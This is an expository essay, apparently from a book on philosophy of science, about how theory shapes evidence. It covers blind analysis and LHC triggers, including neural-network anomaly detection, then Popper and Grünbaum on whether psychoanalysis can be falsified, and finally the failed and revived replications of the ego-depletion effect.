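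Ehrenhaft was more willing than Millikan to count every particle as evidence. An experimenter who keeps every reading includes those from faulty equipment and unsuitable particles, even if keeping them all sounds more honest. Physicists therefore have to select their data, and they need criteria that do not depend on the result.

### Hiding the answer

In a blind analysis, physicists fix all their choices while the result is hidden from them. Chadwick did something similar in Vienna when he hid the order of the counts from the people at the microscope. Franklin quotes guidelines written in 2000 for BABAR, a particle experiment in California, that describe three ways seeing the result can mislead physicists. They may stop looking for mistakes once the number matches a prediction. They may prefer the choice of data that moves the result towards what they expect. And when they have only a few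 events, they may adjust a rule to include or exclude a particular one.

A search for a rare decay shows how blinding works. Physicists wanted to know how often a particle called the D⁺ meson turns into a pion and two muons (a muon is a heavier relative of the electron). They calculated the combined mass of each trio. A real decay gives the mass of the D⁺, while a trio of unrelated particles can give any mass. The team hid every event close to the D⁺ mass. It then used simulated decays and events at other masses to choose its selection rules, called cuts, before looking at the hidden events.

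The same team had already published an analysis without blinding, so Franklin could compare the two. In the earlier analysis, the team had concluded that fewer than 1.8 in 100,000 D⁺ mesons decay in this way, and the blind analysis lowered this limit to 1.5. For decays with two electrons instead of muons, the limit fell from 6.6 to 5.2. The differences are small, so working without blinding had probably done little harm.

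Blinding would have only partly helped Millikan. An assistant could have multiplied all his voltages by a secret factor, so that he could not tell whether a drop agreed with the value he expected. But he could still have seen that one drop disagreed with the others and left it out. To prevent this, he would have needed a rule, fixed in advance, for rejecting drops. Psychologists face the same problem when they choose a statistical analysis.

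Physicists can vary their cuts on stored data and check whether the result holds, but they cannot recover events that their equipment did not record.

### Neutral currents and a forgotten asymmetry

In the early 1970s, physicists at Fermilab planned an experiment called E1A, in which they would fire neutrinos at a target. In the weak-force reactions they knew, a neutrino went in and a muon came out, so they designed the trigger, the device that controls which events are recorded, to respond only if a muon appeared. Franklin, drawing on Peter Galison's history, recounts that physicists then had a rule of thumb that neutrinos never stay neutrinos in such a collision. Reactions in which they do, called neutral currents, produce no muon, so the trigger would have rejected all of them.

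Theorists then pointed out that a new theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam predicted neutral currents. The team changed the trigger before the experiment began, and E1A became one of the first experiments to find these currents. With the original trigger, the data would have agreed with the rule of thumb whether it was true or false, so the likelihood ratio would have been exactly 1.

Earlier experiments had recorded neutral currents, but physicists had attributed the events to stray neutrons. The evidence survived, so others could re-examine it. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, a team tested the neutron explanation by plotting where in its detector the events occurred. Neutrons are soon absorbed, so they should have caused most of their events near the edges, but the events were spread much more evenly.

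In 1928 Richard Cox and his colleagues published the unexpected finding that electrons scattered twice from heavy atoms went more often to one side than to the other. A year later Nevill Mott predicted a different asymmetry, of about 10 per cent, between forward and backward scattering. Experimenters spent the 1930s looking for Mott's effect, and only Cox's student Carl Chase tried to repeat the left-right result.

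The effect Cox had seen was a sign that the weak force violates parity, the symmetry between left and right. Physicists accepted this only in 1957, after Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues showed that cobalt nuclei emit more electrons in one direction along their spin axis than in the other. Cox's electrons came from a radioactive source, so the weak force had produced them and given them a preferred direction of spin. The two scatterings turned this preference into a difference between left and right.

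Theory was not the only cause of the delay. Franklin points out that later experimenters used electrons from hot filaments, which gave stronger and steadier beams. Those electrons have no preferred direction of spin, so repeating the experiment with them would probably have shown no effect. Devotion to Mott's theory also did not make physicists' results agree with it. Their experiments repeatedly failed to find the asymmetry he predicted, until they corrected a fault in the method in the early 1940s. The only results from the 1930s that agreed with the theory came from Emil Rupp, who had made them up. Mott's theory led physicists to neglect a result that it did not cover, but they still published results that contradicted it.

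### What the Large Hadron Collider throws away

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, physicists deliberately discard nearly all their data. Bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second inside each of its two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, and each crossing produces dozens of collisions, which is more data than any computer could store. In CMS, a first trigger built from custom electronics reduces the 40 million crossings a second to 100,000. It has 3.8 microseconds for each decision and rejects 99.75 per cent of crossings, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). Software then examines the remainder and keeps a few thousand a second for full analysis, or roughly one crossing in 10,000.

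Most of the loss doesn't matter, because most collisions are glancing ones that physicists understand well enough. Halkiadakis (2010), in *Introduction to the LHC experiments*, gives expected rates for an early stage of the collider. Out of 100 million collisions a second, about 200 would produce a W boson, a carrier of the weak force, and fewer than one would produce a pair of top quarks, the heaviest known particles. The experiments also save a small random sample that no trigger has filtered, but it can't reveal anything rare, because a million random collisions would contain about two W bosons and almost certainly no top quarks.

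The triggers therefore have to favour promising events, and physicists use theory to decide which events are promising. The theory under test is the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and every force except gravity. Koray Karaca, a philosopher whose work Franklin describes, found that the ATLAS team looked for what many proposed extensions of the Standard Model had in common. Nearly all of them predict heavy particles that decay into lighter ones with a large momentum at right angles to the beam. An early list of ATLAS triggers therefore selected events with, for example, one electron above 25 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of energy) or two muons above 10 GeV.

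This is better than relying on a single rival theory, and the teams can test the triggers by using them to find known heavy particles. But the approach still assumes that new physics will resemble known physics. Fischer, Mellado and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling Hidden Physics at the LHC*, list several kinds of signal that the usual strategies might miss even though the collider already produces them. Some consist only of low-energy particles, and others look like jets, the sprays of ordinary particles that most of the violent collisions produce.

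Discarding data cannot make the Standard Model fit the events that physicists keep. But if the theory fails only in low-energy events, the stored data may still agree with it. The LHC's long record of agreement with the Standard Model is therefore strong evidence against theories that predict conspicuous heavy particles, but weak evidence against those that predict inconspicuous light ones.

Theorists have helped to close some of the gaps, as they did at Fermilab. Their work on particles that travel some distance before decaying led to new triggers, which CMS extended for the run that began in 2022. Another approach, called scouting, stores rough summaries of many more collisions instead of full records of a few. *Search for heavy long-lived charged particles with Level-1 trigger scouting data* (Hayrapetyan, Makarenko and colleagues, 2026) used such summaries from the first trigger. Both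 approaches still require somebody to have thought of the particle, or at least to know what to look for in a rough summary.

### Searching without a target

Most LHC searches begin with a proposed particle and look for the traces it should leave. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021) suggests that this habit may have created blind spots, which would be one explanation for the lack of discoveries. An alternative is to compare all the data with the Standard Model and look for any disagreement. According to *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge* (2021), ATLAS and CMS have both run such searches across thousands of categories of events.

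In 10,000 independent comparisons, chance should produce about 27 deviations of 3σ or more, so physicists running a general search need stronger evidence from each category than they would in a search with one target. They also need precise Standard Model predictions for every category, including those where the calculations are poor.

Machine learning offers a way to search more broadly. One common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the description of an event into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. After training on ordinary collisions, it rebuilds ordinary events well and unfamiliar ones badly. If x₁, x₂ and so on describe the event and x₁′, x₂′ and so on are the rebuilt values, the sum of the squared errors,

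Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

can serve as an anomaly score.

CMS now uses such scores to decide what to record. Its team built two networks into the first trigger: AXOL1TL, which uses the particles and jets that the trigger has already identified, and CICADA, which uses the raw pattern of deposited energy. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) calls this the first use of the method for real-time selection at the LHC. The team trained the networks on randomly chosen crossings. During 2024 the networks selected more than four billion events. Events that no other trigger would have chosen took up less than 1 per cent of the first trigger's output. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that ATLAS followed with a similar trigger, GELATO, for its 2026 data.

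### Are the new triggers free of theory?

Because the CMS networks train on random crossings, *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) concludes that "no signal hypothesis enters at any stage". That is true of the training, but physicists use simulated examples of new physics to choose a design and check that it works. When CMS updated AXOL1TL in 2025, for instance, the team compared the old and new versions by how many events each caught from a set of proposed particles.

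King (2025), in *Deep Learning and Model Independence*, distinguishes a target model, which describes the new physics a search is looking for, from a background model, which describes what is already known. He calls a search model-independent if it has no target model and a well-defined background. On this definition, a search can qualify even if it relies heavily on the Standard Model and theory affects it in other ways. King concedes that testing a network on known proposals brings in assumptions about the signal, but he thinks a network that has really learned the background should also detect things it wasn't tested on.

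The competitions give his optimism mixed support. In the LHC Olympics, as King recounts, teams submitted 18 methods for finding any new particle hidden in three simulated data sets. About half of the methods found the particle in the first set. The second set contained no new particle, but many methods reported one. The third contained a particle that decays in two ways, and no method identified it correctly before the organisers revealed the answer. The successful methods had all reduced the data to a few quantities that physicists had reason to think important, and none succeeded with the full, unprocessed list of particle momenta.

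Philosophers have made similar points about other searches. Beauchemin (2020), in *Signature-Based Model-Independent Searches at the Large Hadron Collider*, argues that even searches meant to avoid bias need theoretical guidance about their target to have a good chance of finding anything. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, conclude that scientists can build a machine-learning model with little theory of the subject but cannot apply or interpret the model without some such theory.

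Both sides are right about different parts of the procedure, and only some of the dependence on theory affects whether the theory can be refuted. Using the Standard Model as background does not protect it from refutation. A network that has learned what ordinary collisions look like makes departures from them easier to find, much as Michelson and Morley used the aether theory to work out what shift to look for. Choosing what counts as a large departure is riskier, because that choice determines which events are kept.

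*DECADE* (2025) identifies a bias of this kind. Existing anomaly triggers tend to favour events with high momentum, as ordinary triggers do, and lose unusual events with low momentum. One reason may be that the score squares the network's errors. If a network misjudges every momentum by 10 per cent, a 20 GeV jet adds 4 (2²) to the score and a 200 GeV jet adds 400 (20²). Designers can reduce this difference by rescaling the inputs, but they may not remove it. *DECADE* proposes a threshold that changes with momentum, so that the trigger keeps the same fraction of ordinary events at every momentum. This would help the trigger keep anomalies with low momentum, but somebody first had to suspect that new physics might appear there.

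As of September 2026, the CMS physicists had not yet searched the four billion events for signals that ordinary triggers cannot select. To refute the Standard Model, they will have to show that strange events occur more often than it predicts, since known particles occasionally produce them too. For that they need to know how many the model predicts and what fraction of those the network would have kept.

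## Psychoanalysis: interpretations that fit any behaviour

In Vienna in 1919, the young Karl Popper began to suspect that two popular theories of the mind were compatible with any behaviour, unlike the Standard Model, which allows only a limited number of strange collisions. One was psychoanalysis. Its founder, Sigmund Freud, held that people repress painful wishes, or push them out of consciousness, and that these wishes then cause dreams, slips of the tongue and neuroses (disorders such as phobias, obsessions and hysteria). The other was the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority.

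### Popper's two men

Popper helped with Adler's work among working-class children. He recalled in *Science* (1962) that he once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained the case in terms of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler said, "Because of my thousandfold experience." Popper replied that with this new case the experience had presumably become "thousand-and-one-fold". He suspected that Adler had also interpreted each earlier case by the theory and then counted it as a confirmation.

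Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of Freud can say that the first man suffers from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex (a boy's unconscious desire for his mother and rivalry with his father). The second has achieved sublimation, which redirects a forbidden impulse towards something admirable. A follower of Adler can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. He came to see this as a weakness of the theories, though their admirers thought it was their great strength.

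Suppose a theory gives each of the two acts a probability of 0.5, and each is just as probable if the theory is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, whichever act occurs. A thousand such cases multiply the odds on the theory by 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1, so they leave the odds unchanged.

People can mistake such explanations for evidence because they choose the probability after they know the outcome. Someone who has just explained a rescue may think the theory made it 90 per cent probable, and so credit the theory with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Ten such cases would multiply the theory's odds by about 357. But he would have said 90 per cent about the drowning too, and two acts that exclude each other cannot both have a probability of 0.9. Popper wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

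Popper contrasted Freud and Adler with Einstein, whose theory of gravity implied that stars near the Sun should appear slightly displaced during an eclipse. The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse might have found no displacement, which is what nearly everyone would have expected before Einstein. Popper admitted that he was simplifying, because about half of the effect follows from older physics. He never found a comparable risk in psychoanalysis. According to *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation*, he still wrote in 1974 that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers".

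### Claims that could fail

Adolf Grünbaum, who had earlier criticised sweeping versions of Duhem's thesis, thought Popper was wrong about Freud. Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, sets out his reply. People sometimes murder children and sometimes rescue them, so a good psychology ought to explain both. Popper made up his example instead of taking one from Freud, and a single example can't show that *none* of a theory's consequences could turn out false. The explanations are also easy only if the analyst may assume repression in one man and sublimation in the other without separate evidence for either. Grünbaum saw no proof that analysts are exempt under Freud's theory from providing such evidence, just as astronomers who attributed the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet had to find the planet.

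Freud also made claims that could fail. He held that nobody becomes paranoid without repressed homosexuality. In 1915 he described a young woman who seemed to be paranoid about a man but at first gave no hint of an attachment to a woman. Freud wrote that he must either give up the theory or accept that she was not paranoid and her complaint about the man was true. At a second interview she mentioned an older woman at her workplace. Freud took this woman to be the original persecutor and kept the theory. We can't know what he would have done without that interview, but he had said what would count against the theory.

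Grünbaum reasoned that if repressing homosexuality is necessary for paranoia, paranoia in men should become rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens. In a 1994 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he argued that existing evidence refuted Freud, because some openly homosexual people are paranoid and some paranoid people feel persecuted only by the opposite sex.

In 1897 Freud himself abandoned the seduction theory, his well-known early idea that sexual abuse in childhood causes hysteria in adults. He did so partly because the theory implied that such abuse was far more common than he could believe. He may have misjudged how common it was, but he let a consequence of the theory count against it. In 1933 he also acknowledged that the recurring dreams of soldiers with war neuroses conflicted with his theory of dreams.

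These cases refute Popper's claim that nothing could contradict Freud, though they do not show that the whole theory is free of vagueness. Wesley Salmon and John Hospers argued in 1959 that one should look at patterns of behaviour instead of single acts. Unconscious hostility towards a father might show itself in many ways, but if the list of signs is finite, a son who shows none of them is not hostile. This is correct, but each sign that a theorist adds to the list makes the diagnosis harder to refute and weakens the support it gets when a sign is found. Suppose that a hostile son always shows at least one sign on the list, and that each sign appears independently in 20 per cent of sons who are not hostile. With three signs, 49 per cent of sons who are not hostile show at least one, so finding one or more has a likelihood ratio of about 2. With ten signs, 89 per cent do, and the ratio falls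 to 1.12.

Even a failed diagnosis need not count against the theory. In a footnote, Popper asked what a patient could do that would convince an analyst that psychoanalysis itself was false, and not merely that a particular diagnosis was wrong.

The philosopher Frank Cioffi blamed Freud's conduct. In his view, Freud stated hypotheses narrowly and then reinterpreted them in a "broader and hazier" way when the evidence contradicted them. Freud also appealed to the behaviour of children and to patients' real histories, but when this evidence went against him, he relied instead on what trained analysts found in their sessions. Grünbaum thought Cioffi had misread the texts, but conceded that most of Freud's defenders, and sometimes Freud, had been unwilling to accept adverse evidence.

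Freud's defenders today can make a similar retreat. In the 1994 exchange, the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the claim about paranoia implausible on its face and said that it hardly mattered. He thought Freud's real achievement was to extend the everyday practice of explaining people by their motives to behaviour that had seemed to make no sense. On this view, the paranoia cases do not refute Freud. But if any particular claim can be false without harm to the approach, it is hard to say what would count against the approach, so Popper's complaint applies again.

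### When the theory helps to produce the data

Grünbaum's own objection is that analysts may influence the evidence they collect, which would be a problem even if all of Freud's claims were precise. Most of that evidence comes from patients in treatment, who report dreams and memories, say whatever comes to mind ("free association") and accept or reject the analyst's interpretations. The analyst believes the theory, and the patient has strong feelings about the analyst. A patient may say what the theory predicts because the analyst expects it. Grünbaum (1986), in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, described clinical data as "artifacts of the analyst's self-fulfilling expectations".

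A tape recording would confirm every word a patient said, but the reason the patient said it would still be in doubt. In Vienna, by contrast, Chadwick's counters reported flashes that probably never happened.

Freud's early work shows how the support between a theory and its evidence can be circular. In *Further Observations on the Defense-Neuropsychoses* (1896), he reported patients' memories of abuse from the third or fourth year of life, and in two cases from the age of two or earlier. He said he would not have believed this if the later neurosis had not made it trustworthy, since only those experiences could explain many of the symptoms. He was using his theory of symptoms to justify trusting the memories while also using them as support for the theory.

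In 1981 Jane Flax defended psychoanalysis by appealing to the theory-dependence of observation. She wrote that no datum is ever observed as it is in itself, so all data are "epistemically contaminated" and Grünbaum was demanding a purity that physics lacks too. Von Eckardt answers that one can accept that all observation depends on theory and still object to some data as biased. People can collect good data about a theory without believing it or even having heard of it. Grünbaum added that Flax had confused interpreting events by a theory with using the theory in a way that brings the events about. This reply succeeds because an analyst's belief can affect what a patient remembers, whereas Michelson and Morley's belief in the aether could not shift the interference fringes.

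Vagueness and contaminated data are separate problems, and a theory can have one without the other. The police could establish beyond doubt that a man who had never spoken to an analyst pushed a child into the water, but their report would not support a theory that fits a rescue equally well. The seduction theory, by contrast, named a definite cause, but much of the evidence for it consisted of memories that patients produced in treatment. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not solve either problem. Supporters of a vague theory must commit to a prediction before they know the outcome, while supporters of a theory with contaminated data need evidence that the analyst had no chance to influence.

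### The tally argument

Freud knew about the problem of suggestion. In a lecture of 1917 he imagined his audience objecting that his discoveries might be nothing but ideas he had forced on his patients. He answered that a doctor can easily persuade a patient of a false theory, but that this affects only the patient's intelligence and not his illness. The patient overcomes his conflicts only if the ideas he is given "tally with what is real in him". Grünbaum named this the tally argument:

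1. A patient overcomes a neurosis only through correct insight into its unconscious causes, which only psychoanalysis can provide.
2. This patient overcame his neurosis in analysis.
3. So the analyst's interpretations of its causes were correct.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Grünbaum thought the strategy brilliant. If wrong interpretations never cured anyone, a single cure would prove an interpretation right, however suggestible the patient was. But suppose that 66 per cent of patients are cured when the interpretations are right and 60 per cent when they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.1, so a cure is weak evidence that the interpretations were right.

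Grünbaum rejected the first premise because many people recover without psychoanalysis. The psychologist Hans Eysenck had estimated that about two thirds of neurotic patients improve anyway, and had argued since 1952 that no adequate study showed psychoanalysis doing better than that. Freud, too, had conceded that some neuroses clear up on their own. Studies from the 1970s suggested that many kinds of psychotherapy are better than none. Some suggested that these work about equally well, and others that behavioural therapy, which does not seek unconscious causes, works better. In 2017 Christiane Steinert and colleagues combined 23 trials of psychodynamic therapy, a usually shorter descendant of psychoanalysis, and likewise found it about as effective as established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

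Equal success does not prove that insight is useless, since different treatments may work in different ways. But it means we can't infer from a cure that the analyst was right. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* describes this as the classic charge against Freud's theory: if something other than insight can explain the cures, the cures support neither his diagnosis nor his account of the treatment.

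Freud and his colleague Josef Breuer had tried to rule out suggestion much earlier. In 1893 they reported that each hysterical symptom vanished when the patient vividly recalled the event that had provoked it. They argued that suggestion would have removed all the symptoms at once, whereas the symptoms disappeared one by one. This was a real attempt at a control, and the result could have gone against them. But Grünbaum pointed out that the doctors had looked for a separate memory behind each symptom, so their patients could have come to expect the symptoms to disappear separately. Freud later found that even his most brilliant results could vanish if his personal relationship with the patient went wrong, and return when the two were reconciled.

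*Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?* argues that the tally argument was less central to Freud's case than Grünbaum claimed. It also denies that the argument was sophisticated, since by the same standard modern evangelists would be equally good methodologists. If the argument was less central, its failure damages Freud less than Grünbaum thought. But Freud still needs another reason to believe that his patients' memories and associations were not products of the treatment.

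### Is suggestion an excuse too?

Nagel made the same complaint about Grünbaum's appeal to suggestion. He described an elderly man who fell asleep whenever stock market reports came on the radio. A psychiatrist told the man that this probably expressed difficult feelings about his father. The man then remembered that his father had told him, more than fifty years earlier, to listen to such reports. He had inherited money and lived as a private scholar, apparently with mixed feelings about his wealth, so Nagel thought the memory fitted the psychiatrist's interpretation. Grünbaum suggested that the man was bored and that the psychiatrist's remark had created a mind-set. Nagel accused him of using suggestion as "an all-purpose alternative explanation", and guessed that if the sleepiness had stopped, Grünbaum would have attributed that to suggestion as well.

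The accusation is a fair warning, because someone who attributes every success of psychoanalysis to suggestion, whatever happens, has a theory as accommodating as Adler's. But others can test for suggestion. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people four stories about their childhoods and said that all of them came from relatives. Three were true, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was false. Seven people at first said they remembered at least part of the false event, and six still did in later interviews. Getting lost is a much milder memory than those Freud reported, and most people resisted the suggestion, but they had only a short booklet and two interviews, not years of treatment. The experiment does not show that the elderly man's memory was false. A letter from his father about the stock market would be better evidence about the memory than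 how well the interpretation fits.

Patients' accounts of why they recovered are weak evidence of the actual cause. Grünbaum cited a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people asked what caused their reactions often give an explanation supplied by their culture instead of consulting any memory of the process. Patients who have spent years in analysis may likewise repeat the detailed explanation they learned there.

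Even if no analyst ever influenced a patient, clinical data would be weak evidence about what causes neurosis, because analysts seldom see healthy people for comparison. Grünbaum likened the problem to testing whether coffee cures colds. Colds go away without coffee, so however many people recovered after drinking it for two weeks, their recovery would not show that coffee cured them. Similarly, finding a repressed wish in 90 out of 100 neurotic patients does not show that the wish causes neurosis. If 90 out of 100 healthy people have it too, the wish does not make neurosis more likely.

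For these reasons Grünbaum wanted evidence from outside treatment, though he later told an interviewer, in Simply Charly's *Testing Freud*, that the findings so far had been "rather sparse". In The New York Review of Books, the psychologist Howard Shevrin described one attempt to supply such evidence. Psychoanalysts chose words that patients with symptoms such as phobias had used and that the analysts thought related to the symptom's unconscious cause. Shevrin's team showed the patients these words, sometimes too briefly for them to notice, and recorded their brain responses. The chosen words formed a group in these responses only when the patients were unaware of them. Shevrin concluded that the words belonged together unconsciously and that some mental defence kept them apart once the patients could read them.

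The result is better evidence than a patient's agreement would have been, because an analyst could not easily produce a pattern of brain activity by suggestion, and the responses might have shown no grouping. It supports the claim that the words were connected in the patient's mind. To learn whether that connection caused the phobia, Shevrin would also have had to look for it in people without a phobia.

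## Ego depletion: a psychological effect with no agreed measure and many possible analyses

In 1998 Roy Baumeister, an American social psychologist, and three colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion". Baumeister and Vohs (2016) recall in *Strength Model of Self-Regulation as Limited Resource* that the name was a homage to Freud, who thought the self was partly made of energy. The theory holds that every act of self-control, such as resisting a temptation or hiding an emotion, draws on one limited supply. People who have just used self-control on one task should therefore do worse on the next. Psychologists can test this on students in half an hour and have done so hundreds of times, but they still disagree about what the results mean.

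### Radishes and chocolate

In the best-known of the 1998 experiments, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. One group could eat the sweets on the table, a second had to leave them alone and eat radishes, and a third got no food. All three groups then tried to solve geometric puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, the chocolate eaters after 19 and the third group after 21. Baumeister and his colleagues concluded that resisting the chocolate had used up something the students needed for the puzzles.

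Most later experiments have the same two steps. First, one group does a task that requires self-control and another does a task that doesn't, and then both do a second task that measures how much self-control is left. Psychologists usually state the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 such tests and found an average d of 0.62. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group does worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

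The average may have been high because experiments that found an effect were more likely to be published. With 20 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if d is at least 0.64. If journals published only significant results in the expected direction, the average of many experiments of this size would exceed 0.64 even if the true effect were zero. In 2015 Evan Carter and colleagues found signs of this bias in the published experiments, and after correcting for it they got an effect close to zero. Methods of correction are disputed, so both sides had reason to want a large new experiment that would be published whatever its result.

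### Twenty-three laboratories

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), led by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, tested 2,141 people in twenty-three laboratories. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their methods and analysis before they saw the data. They used a procedure that Chandra Sripada and colleagues had used in 2014. Participants in the depletion group saw words on a screen and had to respond to an "e" only if no other vowel was close to it, while the other participants followed an easier rule. Everyone then did a task that measured how much their reaction times varied when a misleading cue interfered.

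The average effect was d = 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Even the upper end is only about a quarter of the 2010 figure. According to Discover magazine, all but one of the laboratories had predicted an effect. Two found a significant effect, and a third found a significant one in the opposite direction. In a 2016 commentary, Hagger and Chatzisarantis defended the result, which contradicted their own earlier average, by noting that the corrected estimate had also been close to zero.

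Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, replied that the replication's task had not depleted anyone. In the usual version, people first cross out every "e" on a page until it becomes a habit, and then get a new rule that forces them to hold back. The replication skipped the first step, so in their view participants had no impulse to override. Participants also reported that the task was very frustrating but not tiring. Baumeister and Vohs argued that an experiment that fails to produce depletion does not test its effects.

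The reply is awkward because Baumeister had passed the procedure on to the replicators. He and Vohs explained that the organisers had rejected his other suggestions because they wanted computer tasks that would work in any language. Baumeister and Vohs said that by approving this one they had meant only "Sure, go ahead", but admitted having expected the effect to be robust enough to survive a weak method.

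That expectation affects how much the failure should count against the theory. Suppose a psychologist thinks that, if the theory is true, the task has an 80 per cent chance of depleting people, and that the experiment is certain to detect any depletion. The probability of finding nothing is about 20 per cent if the theory is true and about 95 per cent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is roughly 1 to 5, which lowers the theory's probability from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. If the psychologist gives the task only a 10 per cent chance of working, finding nothing is almost no evidence against the theory. The task may well have been at fault, as Duhem's thesis allows, but those who had expected it to work should still have lost some confidence in the theory. Baumeister and Vohs partly accepted this, writing that the "debacle" had shifted the burden of proof to them and promising a new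 test with well-tried procedures.

### Thirty-six laboratories

Vohs and Brandon Schmeichel, who had both published successful depletion experiments, organised the new test. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 3,531 people tested in 36 laboratories. Experts on depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Twenty laboratories had people cross out letters on paper, this time with the habit-forming step, and then measured how long they persisted with unsolvable puzzles. In the other sixteen, people wrote a story for five minutes, and the depletion group had to avoid every word containing an "a" or an "n". Both groups then answered questions that call for careful guessing, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

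The main analysis gave d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues also calculated a likelihood ratio. They assumed that if the theory was true, the effect would be somewhere around 0.30, roughly midway between the averages from 2010 and 2016. The data were 4.4 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was an effect of that size, which is enough to lower the theory's probability from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent.

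This is good evidence against a medium-sized effect but hardly any against a tiny one. By a rough calculation from the published interval, the main result is about 2.6 times as probable if the true effect is exactly 0.08 as if it is zero. An experiment would need about 4,900 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. The theory does not imply any particular size, so its defenders can claim smaller and smaller effects without contradicting it. But an effect of 0.08 would do little to explain why people break their diets.

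A third project, Dang and colleagues' *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), had a similar result. It tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories and found a small but significant effect, d = 0.10.

### Forty minutes of hard work

Junhua Dang thought the first tasks had been too short. In Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, people spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from something that suddenly appears and draws the eyes. They then had to press a key for some signals and hold back for others. Across 14 samples with 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35 and varied little between samples. The data were more than 700 times as probable with an effect as without one.

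In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister writes that this should settle the matter, and that ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in social psychology. He thinks most failed replications failed because they didn't produce the depleted state. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review by the theory's defenders, had already called ego depletion's replicability well established and recommended longer and stronger first tasks.

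Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist in Toronto who had studied ego depletion and come to doubt it, accepts the new result but not Baumeister's interpretation. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht points out that the original theory was about a special resource that a few minutes of self-control could drain, and that its proponents had insisted depletion was more than fatigue. Psychologists have known for a century that long, hard mental work makes people perform worse. Many attribute this to motivation, arguing that tired people can still make an effort but are less willing to. Inzlicht thinks most of the thousand or so earlier studies are still worthless because their first tasks were too brief.

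Inzlicht seems right about this. The 2025 experiment is strong evidence that 40 minutes of demanding work impairs what people do next. But a decline was about as probable on the motivational account as on the resource account. The result therefore can't show that willpower is a limited supply, just as the discovery of Neptune couldn't decide between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity.

### No gauge for willpower

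Nobody can measure the resource directly. One proposal was that it is blood glucose, but according to *After a pair of self-control-intensive tasks, sucrose swishing improves subsequent working memory*, the usual self-control tasks do not consistently lower it. Researchers therefore infer depletion from poor performance on the second task, which is what depletion is supposed to explain.

Lurquin and Miyake (2017) point out in *Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis* that the theory predicts an effect only if both tasks require self-control and draw on the same supply. To show that a task requires self-control, many researchers cite earlier studies in which it had a depleting effect. This reasoning is circular, because it implies that a task that produces no effect was not a self-control task. Some teams have used multiplying three-digit numbers as the depleting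 task, while others have used it as the easy task for the comparison group. The evidence that all self-control draws on one supply is also circular, since it consists largely of the depletion effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* reports a related caution by Sripada and his colleagues that the tasks vary a great deal and may depend on somewhat different mechanisms.

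Regnault had no independent measure of temperature either, but he could at least test whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other. The 2021 study happened to allow a similar test, because it measured persistence at the puzzles both by how long people worked and by how many sheets they used. In earlier work the two measures had been closely correlated. Here the correlation was only 0.39, and people in the depletion group gave up slightly sooner without making significantly fewer attempts. If both measures track the same resource, at least one of them does so poorly.

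Instead of measuring depletion directly, researchers usually run a manipulation check, asking participants how the first task felt. The check can show that a task was too easy. If both groups report the same effort, an experimenter has little reason to expect a difference afterwards. The check can also hold defenders of the theory to a standard, provided they name the standard in advance. Vohs and colleagues chose reported effort and difficulty as their main check in advance, and the tasks passed it easily. On a scale from 1 to 7, the depletion group averaged 4.52 and the others 2.59.

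But a person can work hard without draining any resource, and the check cannot distinguish hard work from depletion. Different checks also give different results. In the 2021 study, the groups differed greatly in effort and frustration but only slightly in fatigue (3.29 against 2.89), which Baumeister and Vohs had called the closest thing to a reliable measure. A defender can therefore still say that the participants were not properly depleted. Englert and Bertrams (2021) titled their response to the study *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*.

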